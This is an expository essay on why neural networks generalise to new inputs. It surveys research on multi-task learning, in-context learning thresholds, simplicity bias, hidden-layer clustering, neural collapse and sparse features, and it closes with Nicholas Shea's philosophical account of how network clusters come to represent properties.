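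Nava and Wyart found this pattern in word2vec and in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, uses to score possible next words. Their quantitative tests used small, regular parts of the hierarchy and left out words with more than one meaning among the candidates. A language model can thus acquire a hierarchy of concepts from the statistics of word pairs, without any special mechanism for hierarchies. If co-occurrence alone can produce the hierarchy, finding it in a model doesn't show that the model uses it to answer questions about animals.

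### More tasks, fewer examples of each

Hinton's network learned twelve relationships at once, using the same internal representation of each person for all of them. Baxter (1994) argued in *Learning Internal Representations* that this kind of sharing helps because a single task usually contains too little information to show which representation is good. For example, the perfect representation for recognising a handwritten "1" would be a single value that is "yes" for every "1" and "no" for everything else. A network with this representation could learn the task from one example, but the representation would be useless for recognising a "2". A representation that works for many characters has to capture what matters about characters in general, and only a collection of tasks can provide that information.

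Baxter proved that, under certain circumstances, learning a shared representation for n tasks together reduces the number of examples needed for each by a factor of n. If a single task learned alone required 1,000 examples, ten related tasks learned together might require only 100 each. The examples from all ten tasks help the network learn the shared representation, so the reduction is this large only if most of the difficulty lies in learning that representation rather than in what is specific to each task. Once the network has a good representation, it also needs far fewer examples to learn another task of the same kind.

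Present-day language models can do new tasks without any further change to their weights. If the input contains a few examples of a task, the model often continues correctly, which researchers call in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many training tasks a network needs for this. They used a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and gave it a simple mathematical problem. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees up to 16 inputs x, also lists of eight numbers, and after each one it has to predict

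y = w · x + noise

from the earlier pairs of x and y. Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed number of tasks at random, trained the network on fresh examples of those tasks only, and tested it on new ones.

The problem is simple enough to calculate the best possible predictions under two different assumptions. If w must be one of the M training tasks, the best method compares the earlier pairs with each of them. It estimates w as a weighted average of the training tasks, in which task i has a weight proportional to

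exp(−(sum of squared errors of task i on the earlier pairs) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. If w can be any list of numbers from the distribution that produced the training tasks, the best method is ridge regression, which estimates w from the earlier pairs directly:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the earlier inputs, and y contains their answers. Ridge regression does better on new tasks, but the weighted average has a lower expected error on the training tasks, so training favors it.

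With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the weighted average, doing very well on training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions came closer to those of ridge regression, even though this made its training error higher than necessary. Raventós and colleagues then gave the network more examples of the same tasks. When the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, the extra examples eventually moved its predictions towards those of the weighted average. Above the threshold, the extra examples brought its predictions still closer to those of ridge regression. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

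With 32,768 training tasks, the weighted average still did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the training tasks did not cover the possibilities densely enough for every new task to lie close to an old one. The threshold also rose only from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ when Raventós and colleagues increased the length of w from 8 to 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the length. The network was also not just blurring the tasks it had seen, because it did better on new tasks than a version of the weighted average that treats each training task as a cloud of similar ones, even when they chose the cloud size that gave the best results.

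No one knows whether language models have such a threshold. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them.

### Why a network would give up a lower training error

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this behaviour as a trade-off between error and complexity. They compare a memorising strategy, which assumes that every task is one of the training tasks, with a generalising strategy, which assumes only that every task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. The memorising strategy becomes more complex as the number of training tasks grows, because the network has to store each one, while the complexity of the generalising strategy stays the same. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each strategy and measuring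 the size of the resulting files.

They treat the network's output as a mixture of the two strategies. The log-odds of memorising over generalising are

γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − C

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the average error of memorising is on the training tasks, and C is a penalty for its greater complexity. The constants α and γ describe how quickly evidence accumulates, and a third constant, β, enters into C. Early in training, N is small and the penalty decides the matter, so the network generalises. As N grows, the first term can overtake the penalty, and the network then loses its ability to do new tasks. More training tasks increase C and so delay this change. The order is not universal, since networks that learn addition modulo a prime can fit their training samples long before they get new sums right.

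Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to some of their training runs and compared the formula with the networks' predictions, including under conditions they had not used for the fit. The average R² on regression was 0.97, and they got similar results on a classification task and a task in which the network estimates the mixture of balls in an urn. These results strongly support the trade-off where there are only two strategies, but give much weaker support for applying the formula to language models, where nobody can list the possible strategies or compress them to measure their complexity.

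The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. According to Raventós and colleagues, the network comes ever closer to ridge regression, and quadrupling the training time for their smaller network did not move the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks the network drifts slowly towards memorising, so a threshold could mark the point where the drift takes longer than the experiment. However, their main evidence comes from the urn task, so it does not settle what would happen in the regression experiment. According to the formula, the time before memorising takes over can also become practically infinite if there are so many training tasks that the two strategies give almost the same answers, because ΔL is then close to zero.

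Larger networks were more likely to memorise in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments. Raventós and colleagues likewise found that widening or deepening their small network raised its threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

### The preference for simple functions

The penalty C is based on the assumption that networks are biased towards simple solutions. In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis looked for the source of this bias in untrained networks. Their network has seven inputs and one output, each 0 or 1. The inputs can be combined in 2⁷ = 128 ways, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. The network can represent almost all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues chose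 its weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function appeared.

If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice. Instead, a few appeared very often, and all of these were simple in the sense that one can compress their list of outputs into a short description. The results fit a bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

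where P(f) is the probability of function f, K(f) is its approximate complexity, and a and b are constants. Extending the observed curve to all functions suggests that their probabilities differ by about 39 orders of magnitude, although no sample of ten billion could confirm this directly.

Random weights are not trained weights, so the result bears on training only if training also tends to find functions that many settings of the weights produce. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that it picks almost evenly among the settings that fit all the training samples. In that case, a theorem from PAC-Bayes theory limits the average error ε on new draws from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ,

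−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

where m is the number of training samples and P(U) is the probability that random weights fit all of them. Take 1,000 samples with two possible labels and δ = 0.05. If P(U) is 10⁻³⁰, the error is at most about 8%. If the network had no preference among functions, P(U) would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for any set of labels, and the limit would be about 51%, which is no better than guessing. This fits the contrast that Zhang and colleagues found between true and random labels, because many more settings of the weights will produce labels that follow a simple rule.

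Changing the strength of a network's preference for simplicity can test whether that preference makes the network generalise or merely accompanies some other property that does. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a similar task in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*. They used a type of unit for which larger random starting weights make the preference weaker. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. The networks with the weaker preference made many more mistakes on the test inputs when the correct function was simple, but both kinds of network did badly when it was very complex.

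Mingard and colleagues estimate that even with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This preference failed because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a slightly weaker preference leaves most of the total probability on complex functions. In the networks that generalised well, as complexity increased, the probability of a single function fell at about the same rate as the number of functions rose, so no level of complexity dominated.

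This experiment is good evidence that the preference for simplicity causes the success, at least in small networks. It doesn't show that the simplest function consistent with the training samples is the correct one. In the networks with the strong preference, the function that training reached most often was usually simpler than the correct function, and the network was wrong on the test inputs where the two differed. Mingard and colleagues cite theorems which imply that, averaged over all possible target functions, a learner that prefers simple functions does no better than one that chooses at random. The preference helps only because many of the functions that people want networks to learn are simple.

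What counts as simple also depends on the network and the encoding. In Marcus's copying task, two short rules fit the even numbers equally well, and the one a network approximated depended on whether it shared weights across positions. A network can also learn a property that is easy to extract from the encoding instead of a more reliable one. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several measures of complexity, which mostly agreed but differed in the regularities they could detect. They left open which measure best matches the regularities of the real world.

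## How the hidden layers sort a new input

A trained network's weights stay fixed while it processes a new input. The input produces a point in the state space of each layer, and the network's answer depends on where those points fall. Shea proposes that the answer is often right because of the clusters that training samples form in the hidden layer. If a new input's point falls into one of these clusters, the rest of the network processes it in much the same way as the samples there.

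### Finding the clusters

To find the clusters, a researcher trains the network until it gets most of the training samples right, then presents the samples again with the weights fixed and records the hidden activations for each one as a point. The researcher sets aside the samples the network still gets wrong, measures the distance between every pair of remaining points, and groups points that are close to each other and far from the rest. "Close" is relative to the size of the region the points fill, and a cluster can have vague edges.

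Nearby points get similar treatment because the next layer applies the same weights to all of them. If two inputs produce the hidden activations h₁ and h₂, and W is the matrix of weights to the next layer, the totals that reach that layer differ by W(h₁ − h₂). The size of this difference is limited:

‖W(h₁ − h₂)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Suppose that factor is 3 and a new input's point lies 0.1 from that of a training sample. No total can then differ by more than 0.3. If the sample gives the correct output unit a total of 4, the new input gives it at least 3.7, and in NETtalk the unit's activation would be about 0.98 in both cases.

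The next layer can treat two points the same way even when they are far apart. If the difference between them lies in a direction that W multiplies by zero, both produce the same totals. Shea's claim that proximity is the only way to ensure similar treatment in the next layer is therefore too strong. Shea himself notes that a network has to bring distant points together at some stage, because inputs with the same correct answer usually start out scattered across the input layer's state space.

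On this account, a new input can have an encoding unlike that of any training sample and still land in a cluster of training samples in the hidden layer. This explains a correct answer only if the input lands there because it shares a property with those samples that matters for the task. An input that lands in the cluster without having the property will usually get a wrong answer. Shea uses this to argue that clusters have content, but researchers can test the mechanism without settling that question. He cites several experiments in which new samples fell into existing clusters, and others in which networks without clusters in a hidden layer also failed on new samples.

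### Vowels, nouns and animals

Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged NETtalk's hidden activations for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" with /k/. They then repeatedly joined the closest averages or groups until they had a single tree. The tree's main split separated vowels from consonants, and below it similar sounds formed smaller groups.

In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Elman trained a network to predict the next word in short sentences made from 29 words. Each word had its own input unit, so the encodings of "cat" and "dog" were no more alike than those of "cat" and "eat". After training, he averaged the hidden activations for each word over all its occurrences and grouped similar averages into a tree. The tree separated nouns from verbs, then animate nouns from inanimate ones, and words for people from words for animals.

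He also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", whose input unit had never been active in training, and ran the sentences through the network without further training. The average for "zog" took much the same place in the tree as "man" had. The weights from its input unit were untrained, so its position presumably came from the surrounding words, which affect the hidden layer because the network feeds the layer's previous activations back into it. A familiar context can thus lead the network to group a new item correctly even when it has learned nothing about the item's own encoding.

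Both trees compare averages, so they don't show how far individual inputs spread around those averages. Two groups can have well-separated averages and still overlap, and a new input in the overlap could end up in either group.

### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured the spread in image classifiers' last hidden layer, from which the output layer computes one total for each class. They trained 480 networks of three designs on seven image datasets, and continued training long after the networks had practically stopped making errors on the training images.

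Let h be the activations for a training image, μ_c the average activations for its class c, and μ_G the average of all the class averages. The spread within classes, Σ_W, is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images. The spread between classes, Σ_B, is the average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over all classes. The measure of collapse is

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where C is the number of classes, Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and multiplying by the pseudo-inverse Σ_B† is the matrix counterpart of dividing by Σ_B. A value near zero means that each class has shrunk almost to a point compared with the distances between classes.

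The measure fell as training continued, and Papyan and colleagues called this neural collapse. The class averages also moved towards a symmetrical arrangement, equally far from μ_G and with the angle between any two of them, measured at μ_G, as wide as possible. With ten classes, that angle is about 96 degrees.

This arrangement turns the output layer into a simple sorting rule. Measure everything from μ_G, so that g = h − μ_G is the position of an input and m_c = μ_c − μ_G is the position of a class average. Then

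‖g − m_c‖² = ‖g‖² − 2g·m_c + ‖m_c‖²

The first term is the same for every class. The last term is too, because all the class averages are equally far from μ_G. The nearest class average is therefore the one with the largest g·m_c. The output layer's weights for each class come to point in the same direction as that class's m_c, so the class with the nearest average also gets the highest total.

Papyan and colleagues checked this rule on test images. As training continued, the share of images on which the network's answer differed from the nearest class average approached zero. This is good evidence for Shea's picture in classifiers, since the network gives a new photograph the label of the class whose training average is nearest. But a network can follow the rule on every photograph and still mislabel some cats as dogs, because it places them nearest to the dog average. The additional training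 improved test accuracy by a median of only about 0.35 percentage points, and two of the three ImageNet networks became less accurate.

### How tightly new inputs cluster

The collapse of the training samples need not extend to new inputs. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, studied this with a simpler measure, which compares two classes at a time:

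V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

Var₁ and Var₂ are the average squared distances of the points in classes 1 and 2 from their own class averages. If both are 1 and the class averages are 10 apart, V is 0.01.

Galanti and colleagues proved that if V is small for the training samples of two classes, it is likely to be small for new samples of those classes too, provided there are enough training samples and the two classes' averages stay far enough apart. In their experiments, V fell for both training and test images as the networks trained. It also fell for classes absent from training, though it usually stayed larger for them. Networks trained on more classes, up to 60, formed tighter clusters for the classes they had not seen.

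When unseen classes form clusters, a few examples are enough to locate them. Galanti and colleagues kept the hidden layers fixed and fitted a new output layer to five unseen classes from a small version of ImageNet. Their best version classified 61% of new images correctly with one example per class and 75% with five, compared with 20% for guessing. They also derived a limit on the expected error of a rule that picks the class with the nearest average. For k classes with n examples each, the limit is 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n). With five classes and five examples of each, the limit is about 8% when V is 0.001, but it is uninformative when V is above about 0.013 because it then exceeds 100%.

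Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) were more sceptical in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They distinguished two ways new inputs could collapse. In weak test collapse, every new input ends up at one of a few points, whether or not it is the right one. In strong test collapse, every new input ends up at the point for its most probable class. Both definitions require the collapse to happen for a training set of any fixed size as training continues indefinitely. Strong collapse is therefore practically impossible, since even a network trained on ten images would have to sort new ones as well as any classifier could.

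Hui and colleagues trained several types of network on five collections of images. The spread of the training images often fell close to zero, but the spread of the test images never became negligible by either the weak or the strong measure. They concluded that neural collapse mainly concerns how networks fit their training samples. Training on more images reduced the spread of the test images, but they point out that any network with fewer test errors would need less spread.

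The two groups' measurements are compatible. Galanti and colleagues showed that the clusters of new inputs become tighter, especially with more training data, whereas Hui and colleagues asked whether the clusters shrink to points. A network can answer correctly without this collapse, because a new input only has to be closer to the right centre than to any other. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) treats this weaker condition separately from collapse.

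Complete collapse would even be harmful for some purposes. Suppose a network learns only to separate animals from objects in CIFAR10, and all new images collapse to two points, one shared by the six animal classes and the other by the four object classes. A later layer can name only one class for each point, so it would be right about at most two of the ten equally large classes, or 20% of the images. Hui and colleagues trained networks on a similar two-way task and then on the original classes, and the networks that had collapsed more in the first stage did worse in the second. This need not contradict Galanti and colleagues' result, because their networks learned up to 60 classes and had to preserve many more distinctions.

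How much a layer collapses also depends on its depth. Hui and colleagues found that in a small network with three hidden layers, the last layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first layer least. They consider this result preliminary, but it suggests that a network sorts an input gradually, layer by layer.

### Right answers without tight clusters

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks need tight clusters to generalise. On CIFAR10, a network trained with a penalty that kept the training samples of each class spread out was as accurate on new images as one trained without the penalty. In a network that learned arithmetic, clusters began to tighten while it could still answer only the training samples correctly. Success on new inputs was more closely connected with flatness, which means that small changes to the weights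 hardly increase the training error. When the researchers steered networks away from flat solutions, the networks took longer to generalise.

One can construct a network whose training samples collapse perfectly into clusters while its new inputs go to the wrong ones. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) reports a less artificial case, in which networks that all had 100% training accuracy differed widely in their accuracy on test images depending on which class took which position in the symmetrical arrangement. One therefore can't tell from the tightness of the training clusters how accurately a network will sort new inputs.

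More recent work supports treating collapse and generalisation as separate. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) proposes a measure of generalisation that worked on CIFAR10 whether or not a penalty prevented collapse. The comparison is slightly uneven because the network with the penalty was trained on 40,000 images and the other on 50,000. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* disputes that deep networks usually collapse, citing measurements in which the variation within a class remained important.

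These results show that a network doesn't need tight clusters to answer correctly. It may still need looser grouping, because a penalty can spread out the points of a class without moving them closer to another class's centre.

### Directions instead of clusters

An image classifier has to put each photograph into one class, but a language model has to keep track of many properties of a text at once, such as its language, its subject and whether the current word is part of a quotation. Thirty independent yes-or-no properties can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about a billion. If every combination needed its own cluster, training would not have formed a cluster for most new texts.

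Researchers therefore usually describe a language model's activations as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction in the layer's state space, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly the text activates that feature. For any one text, most of the f's are zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that a small network can represent more features than it has units if few features are active at once. The directions then overlap slightly, and a single unit responds to several unrelated features. Researchers often find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations from a small number of active features.

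Directions allow similar treatment without overall closeness. If w contains the weights to one unit in the next layer, the total that reaches it is

w·h ≈ w·b + f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + f₃(w·d₃) + …

A feature with a given strength adds the same amount to a unit's total regardless of what else is in the text. Two texts that share a feature at the same strength therefore get the same contribution from it, even if the network represents them as distant points. The unit then applies its nonlinear function to the total, so the feature's effect on the unit's output can still depend on the other features.

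Much of Shea's explanation still holds after this change. A new input still gets the right answer because it produces a state that training samples also produced and that later layers already handle correctly. Shea also rejected interpreting hidden units one at a time, and superposition is a further reason not to do so. One of the two versions of his proposal resembles the newer description, because it takes the centres of the clusters as basic patterns and treats every other pattern of activation as a combination of them. His other, stronger version ignores differences within a cluster, although he allows for a finer level of description where later layers use those differences. This version is less suitable for language models, because a text can share one feature with some training samples and another feature with others.

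The list of features found in a network depends partly on the method used to find them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations of a language model, changing only the random starting weights. They report that only about 30% of the features in one large autoencoder matched those in another.

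### One feature in unlike texts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced the features involved in its answers. The encodings of the three questions have little in common, but all three activated the same features for smallness and for opposites. These in turn activated a shared feature for largeness. Other features represented the language and determined which word the model produced. When the researchers replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language, so the shared features helped produce the answer.

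Another shared feature was active when the model calculated 36 + 59. It responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and it favoured answers that end in 5. It was also active in texts that contained no explicit sum. In some journal citations, for example, the model could work out the year of publication by adding the volume number to the year before the first volume. In a table of measurements, the model could add a typical duration to a starting time to get the end time of the next measurement.

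These cases show how a network can apply what it learned in one kind of text to another that looks quite different. Claude's training data probably included questions in all three languages as well as citations and tables, so the cases don't show that it succeeded on a kind of text absent from its training set. With this method, Lindsey and colleagues obtained a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the features belong to a simplified replacement for parts of the model.

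### Inputs that fit no cluster

A classifier that picks the nearest class average always gives an answer, even for an input that is far from every average. If its only classes are cats and dogs, it will label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog. Such a network often responds to unfamiliar inputs in a more orderly way than one might expect.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested networks on inputs increasingly unlike their training samples, such as photographs with more and more noise. They report that the outputs often drifted towards a constant answer, close to the one that would give the lowest average training error if the network gave it for every input. For a classifier with the usual error function, that answer is the share of each class in the training set. If 90% of the training images were cats, the network would drift towards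 a probability of 90% for "cat", whatever the new image showed.

Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the activations. The output layer computes Wh + b, where b contains a constant for each class. Unfamiliar inputs tended to produce smaller activations h, so the constants had more influence on the answer. They found this pattern in several types of network, but it doesn't always hold. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (2019) that many networks do the opposite if one multiplies an input by an ever larger number. The activations then grow, and the network's confidence in a single class approaches 100%. Ordinary photographs can't become extreme in this way because their pixel values have a fixed range.

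The size of the activations can also help detect objects from unknown classes. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that methods that use the output totals work because they detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Such methods should therefore fail when an image contains a familiar object next to an unknown one, because the familiar object activates its usual features and keeps the total high.

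*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out a related weakness. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that distinguish them. If an aeroplane has some of the features the network associates with cats, the network can confidently classify it as a cat. An input's position inside a cluster is therefore weak evidence that it belongs there, because the properties that would set it apart may have no effect on the layer.

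Language models also have default answers, and training can change them. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that as questions became less familiar, a model's answers moved towards those it had learned late in training to give to unfamiliar questions. If the correct answer to those training questions was "I don't know", the model gave that answer to other unfamiliar questions too. Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for declining to answer were active by default, and features for well-known people and things suppressed them. This suppression could still occur when the model had learned a person's name but little else about the person, and the model then gave a made-up answer.

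### Whether separate networks form the same structure

If clusters or features explain why different networks succeed at the same task, separately trained networks should have similar ones. One can't compare their activations unit by unit, because the units play different roles and the layers may differ in size. Laakso and Cottrell (2000) solved this problem in *Content and Cluster Analysis* by giving two networks the same inputs, measuring the distance between the hidden-layer activations for every pair of inputs in each network, and calculating the correlation between the two lists of distances. A high correlation means that inputs that are close together in one network are usually close together in the other.

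They applied this method to small networks that classified colours. The correlations were high even between networks with different input encodings or different numbers of hidden units, as long as the hidden layers were not too small. Some of this similarity may arise because all the networks learned the same few colour categories. But a shared task does not guarantee similar hidden layers. Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks with large starting weights gave the same outputs even though their hidden layers were arranged differently.

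*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that as networks become more capable, their internal structures converge on a shared model of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. Huh and colleagues gave photographs to image networks and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours were the same in both networks. Better language models matched the image networks more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

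Part of the apparent convergence between networks comes from how similarity is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks' representations have no real correspondence. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores obtained after shuffling the items. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of points then disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were.

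The evidence for similarity is stronger for networks that all process text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues trained a system to translate one text model's vectors into another's. The system was never given both models' vectors for the same text. This translation would be impossible if the models' vector spaces had no common structure. But the models had learned from similar kinds of text, so the common structure could come from the statistics of that text as well as from the things it describes.

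## Why properties of things in the world enter the explanation

If a new photograph falls in a cluster of training photographs of dogs, the later layers process it much as they process those photographs, and the network answers "dog". This explains why the network gives that answer, but not why the answer is correct. Shea argues that explaining its correctness requires mentioning the property the new item shares with the training samples, in this case being a dog. Shea also argues that the network's internal states represent this property. The case for the first claim is stronger, and one can accept it while doubting the second.

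### From clusters to things

Someone who looks only at the activations can conclude that the network carries out the same operations on new items as on old ones. But those operations could have given wrong answers for the new items. That they keep giving right ones probably isn't chance, so something about the new items must explain it. In Shea's view, the items' encodings can't explain it, because they differ from everything in the training set. The explanation must therefore be properties of the items themselves that matter for the task.

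A new combination of letters in NETtalk's window is a new input if we describe the network as a function from one list of numbers to another. But the input is often not new under the network's embedded function, because the middle letter is another letter that stands for a vowel.

Shea presents this as an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. It resembles the "no-miracles" argument in the philosophy of science, according to which the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Such an argument is only as strong as the case against other explanations, and sometimes there is another one. Encodings can be related even if they have no active units in common. Mitchell and Bowers' convolutional network copied odd numbers after training on even ones because its shared weights process a 1 in the last position the same way as a 1 in any other. This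 explanation involves nothing beyond the digits, because the task is only about digits.

The same kind of network can recognise a dog that has moved to another part of the picture, although the move changes most of the pixel values. The shared weights explain why the network's answer stays the same, but they do not explain why that answer is still correct. It is still correct because moving a dog does not change what kind of animal it is. If the task were to report the dog's position, the correct answer would change. So when a task concerns things rather than their encodings, the explanation has to include facts about those things.

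Shea accepts that the encodings must contain the information the network needs, even if it is scattered across them in a complicated way. In principle, one could list every encoding that leads to NETtalk's vowel cluster. But the list would include the encodings of any consonants that the network mistakes for vowels, and nothing about those encodings would mark them as mistakes.

### Four conditions

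Shea doesn't claim that all networks succeed in this way. He argues that one should describe a network's hidden clusters as representing something if it meets four conditions:

1. The network gives correct answers for some items whose encodings differ from those of the training samples.
2. These items fall into hidden-layer clusters that contain training samples.
3. They fall there because they have some property in common with those samples, where this is a property of the items and not just of their encodings.
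4. The property is relevant to the task.

NETtalk gives mostly correct phonemes for new words, and whether a letter stands for a vowel is clearly relevant to its pronunciation. It is less certain that the new words fell into the old clusters, because Sejnowski and Rosenberg's tree is based on averages and doesn't show where individual words fell.

The causal condition is the hardest to check. If every point in a cluster comes from a vowel, then being a vowel correlates with landing there, but so does anything else vowels have in common, such as often standing between consonants. To find out which property matters, researchers would have to vary one while keeping the other fixed and see whether the points move. The cluster analyses that Shea cites did not include this test. They are good evidence that networks group items in ways people recognise, but weaker evidence about why a particular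 item ends up in its group. Shea treats how many networks meet all four conditions as an open empirical question.

### What a cluster represents

In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) urges theorists to state explicitly which parts of a network they think carry content. He proposes that clusters do, and he gives a rule for finding out what each cluster represents.

To apply the rule, one takes the correctly classified training samples that fall into a given cluster of the trained network and looks for a property P that they all share. P must also distinguish them from the samples in the layer's other clusters and be causally or constitutively relevant to whether an item has the properties that the outputs represent. When the cluster is active, it represents that the current item has P.

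Every sample in NETtalk's vowel cluster comes from an English word, but so does every sample in the consonant cluster, so this property doesn't distinguish them. If all the vowels in the training set happened to come from words the child spoke before lunch, and all the consonants from words spoken after it, the time of day would distinguish the clusters, but it has nothing to do with which phoneme is correct. Being a vowel passes all three tests. It is constitutively relevant because being a vowel is part of what makes a sound the "a" in "cat" rather than /k/.

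The content has the form of a complete statement, roughly "this is a vowel", so it can be true or false, even though the network's state has no separate parts for "this" and "vowel". If the "y" in "yes" produces a point in the vowel cluster, the network misrepresents a consonant as a vowel and will probably give it a vowel sound. The output may still be correct, because a later layer may happen to correct the hidden layer's mistake. Conversely, the hidden layer can correctly represent a letter as a vowel while the output layer produces the wrong vowel.

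The rule gives odd results unless the four conditions also hold. Shea mentions a network that was supposed to detect tanks in photographs but learned to respond to the lighting instead. Suppose its hidden layer had formed one cluster for each answer. The samples in one cluster all contained tanks, the others did not, and the presence of a tank was relevant to the task, so the rule alone would imply that the cluster represented tanks. The rule would also exclude lighting, which explains what the network did, because lighting has no bearing on whether a tank is present. The requirement that new items land in a cluster because of the property prevents the cluster from counting as a representation of tanks. But Shea can then explain the failure only by saying that the network was sensitive to the wrong property, not by saying that its clusters represented that property.

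### One property in three roles

In Shea's account, properties of the training samples cause the network's structure to develop, explain why correct performance extends to new items, and allow someone who knows the samples and the task to predict which new items the network will get right. Shea tentatively suggests defining content in these terms. A state would represent the property that caused it to become part of an embedded function, provided this function extends to new cases.

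In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea explains how a property can cause a representation to develop in a network before anything there represents that property. One property carries correlational information about another if its presence changes the probability of the other. NETtalk's hidden units carried such information about vowels, and about many other things, even when their weights were random. But the hidden layer had no vowel cluster yet, and almost everyone agrees that a mere correlation is not a representation. Training then produced the cluster, and we can explain how in terms of correlations and weight changes, without saying what any hidden state represented during the process.

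NETtalk suggests that a system can acquire a representation without first having others to build it from. This is part of an argument against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that people can acquire a concept only by testing hypotheses, which they must already be able to represent. He concluded that most concepts are innate.

The experiments on hidden structure, including those with Rumelhart's network, support the causal role. But a distal property can affect the weights only through the encodings and the correct answers. If two properties always occur together in the training samples and no encoding separates them, training can't favour one over the other. We then can't tell from the training samples which property the network will follow in a new input that has only one of them, so a property can play one role without the other.

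### Why a carburettor represents nothing

A carburettor, which mixes air and fuel for an engine, also has an embedded function, but nobody would say it represents fuel. Shea therefore asks what else representation requires.

One suggestion comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that base content on biological functions. The philosopher Ruth Millikan describes a representation as a link between a system that produces it and a system that acts on it. When a honeybee dances in the hive, other bees fly to the place the dance indicates. In the bees' evolutionary past, these flights helped the hive only when there was nectar at that place, so on her account that is what the dance represents. Shea adds that the producer must be sensitive to the relevant condition. If bees danced at random, other bees would sometimes find nectar by luck, but the dances would carry no information about where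 it was.

Shea's other suggestion is projection, and he eventually combines the two. In the combined account, a representation links a producer to a consumer, its content is the condition under which the resulting behaviour succeeds, and this content explains how successful behaviour extends to new cases. He proposes that these conditions are sufficient for content, but does not claim they are necessary.

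Projection alone would not exclude the carburettor as a case of representation. Engineers might test a design with fuel from three suppliers and find that it also works with fuel from a fourth, because all four fuels evaporate similarly. A property of the tested fuels would then explain the design's success with the new one, without anything representing that property. The difference seems to be that fuel acts on a carburettor directly through the properties that matter, whereas a dog affects an image classifier only through a list of pixel values. The classifier has to respond to dogs through internal states that can also occur when there is no dog, and this possibility of error is a better reason to speak of representation than projection alone.

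### Who decides what is correct

Projection requires a standard of correctness. For NETtalk, that standard was the researchers' choice of phonemes. Shea's account of content depends on the same choice. On this account, the outputs have content because the people who train the network interpret them in a certain way, and the hidden clusters have content only because they help produce those outputs.

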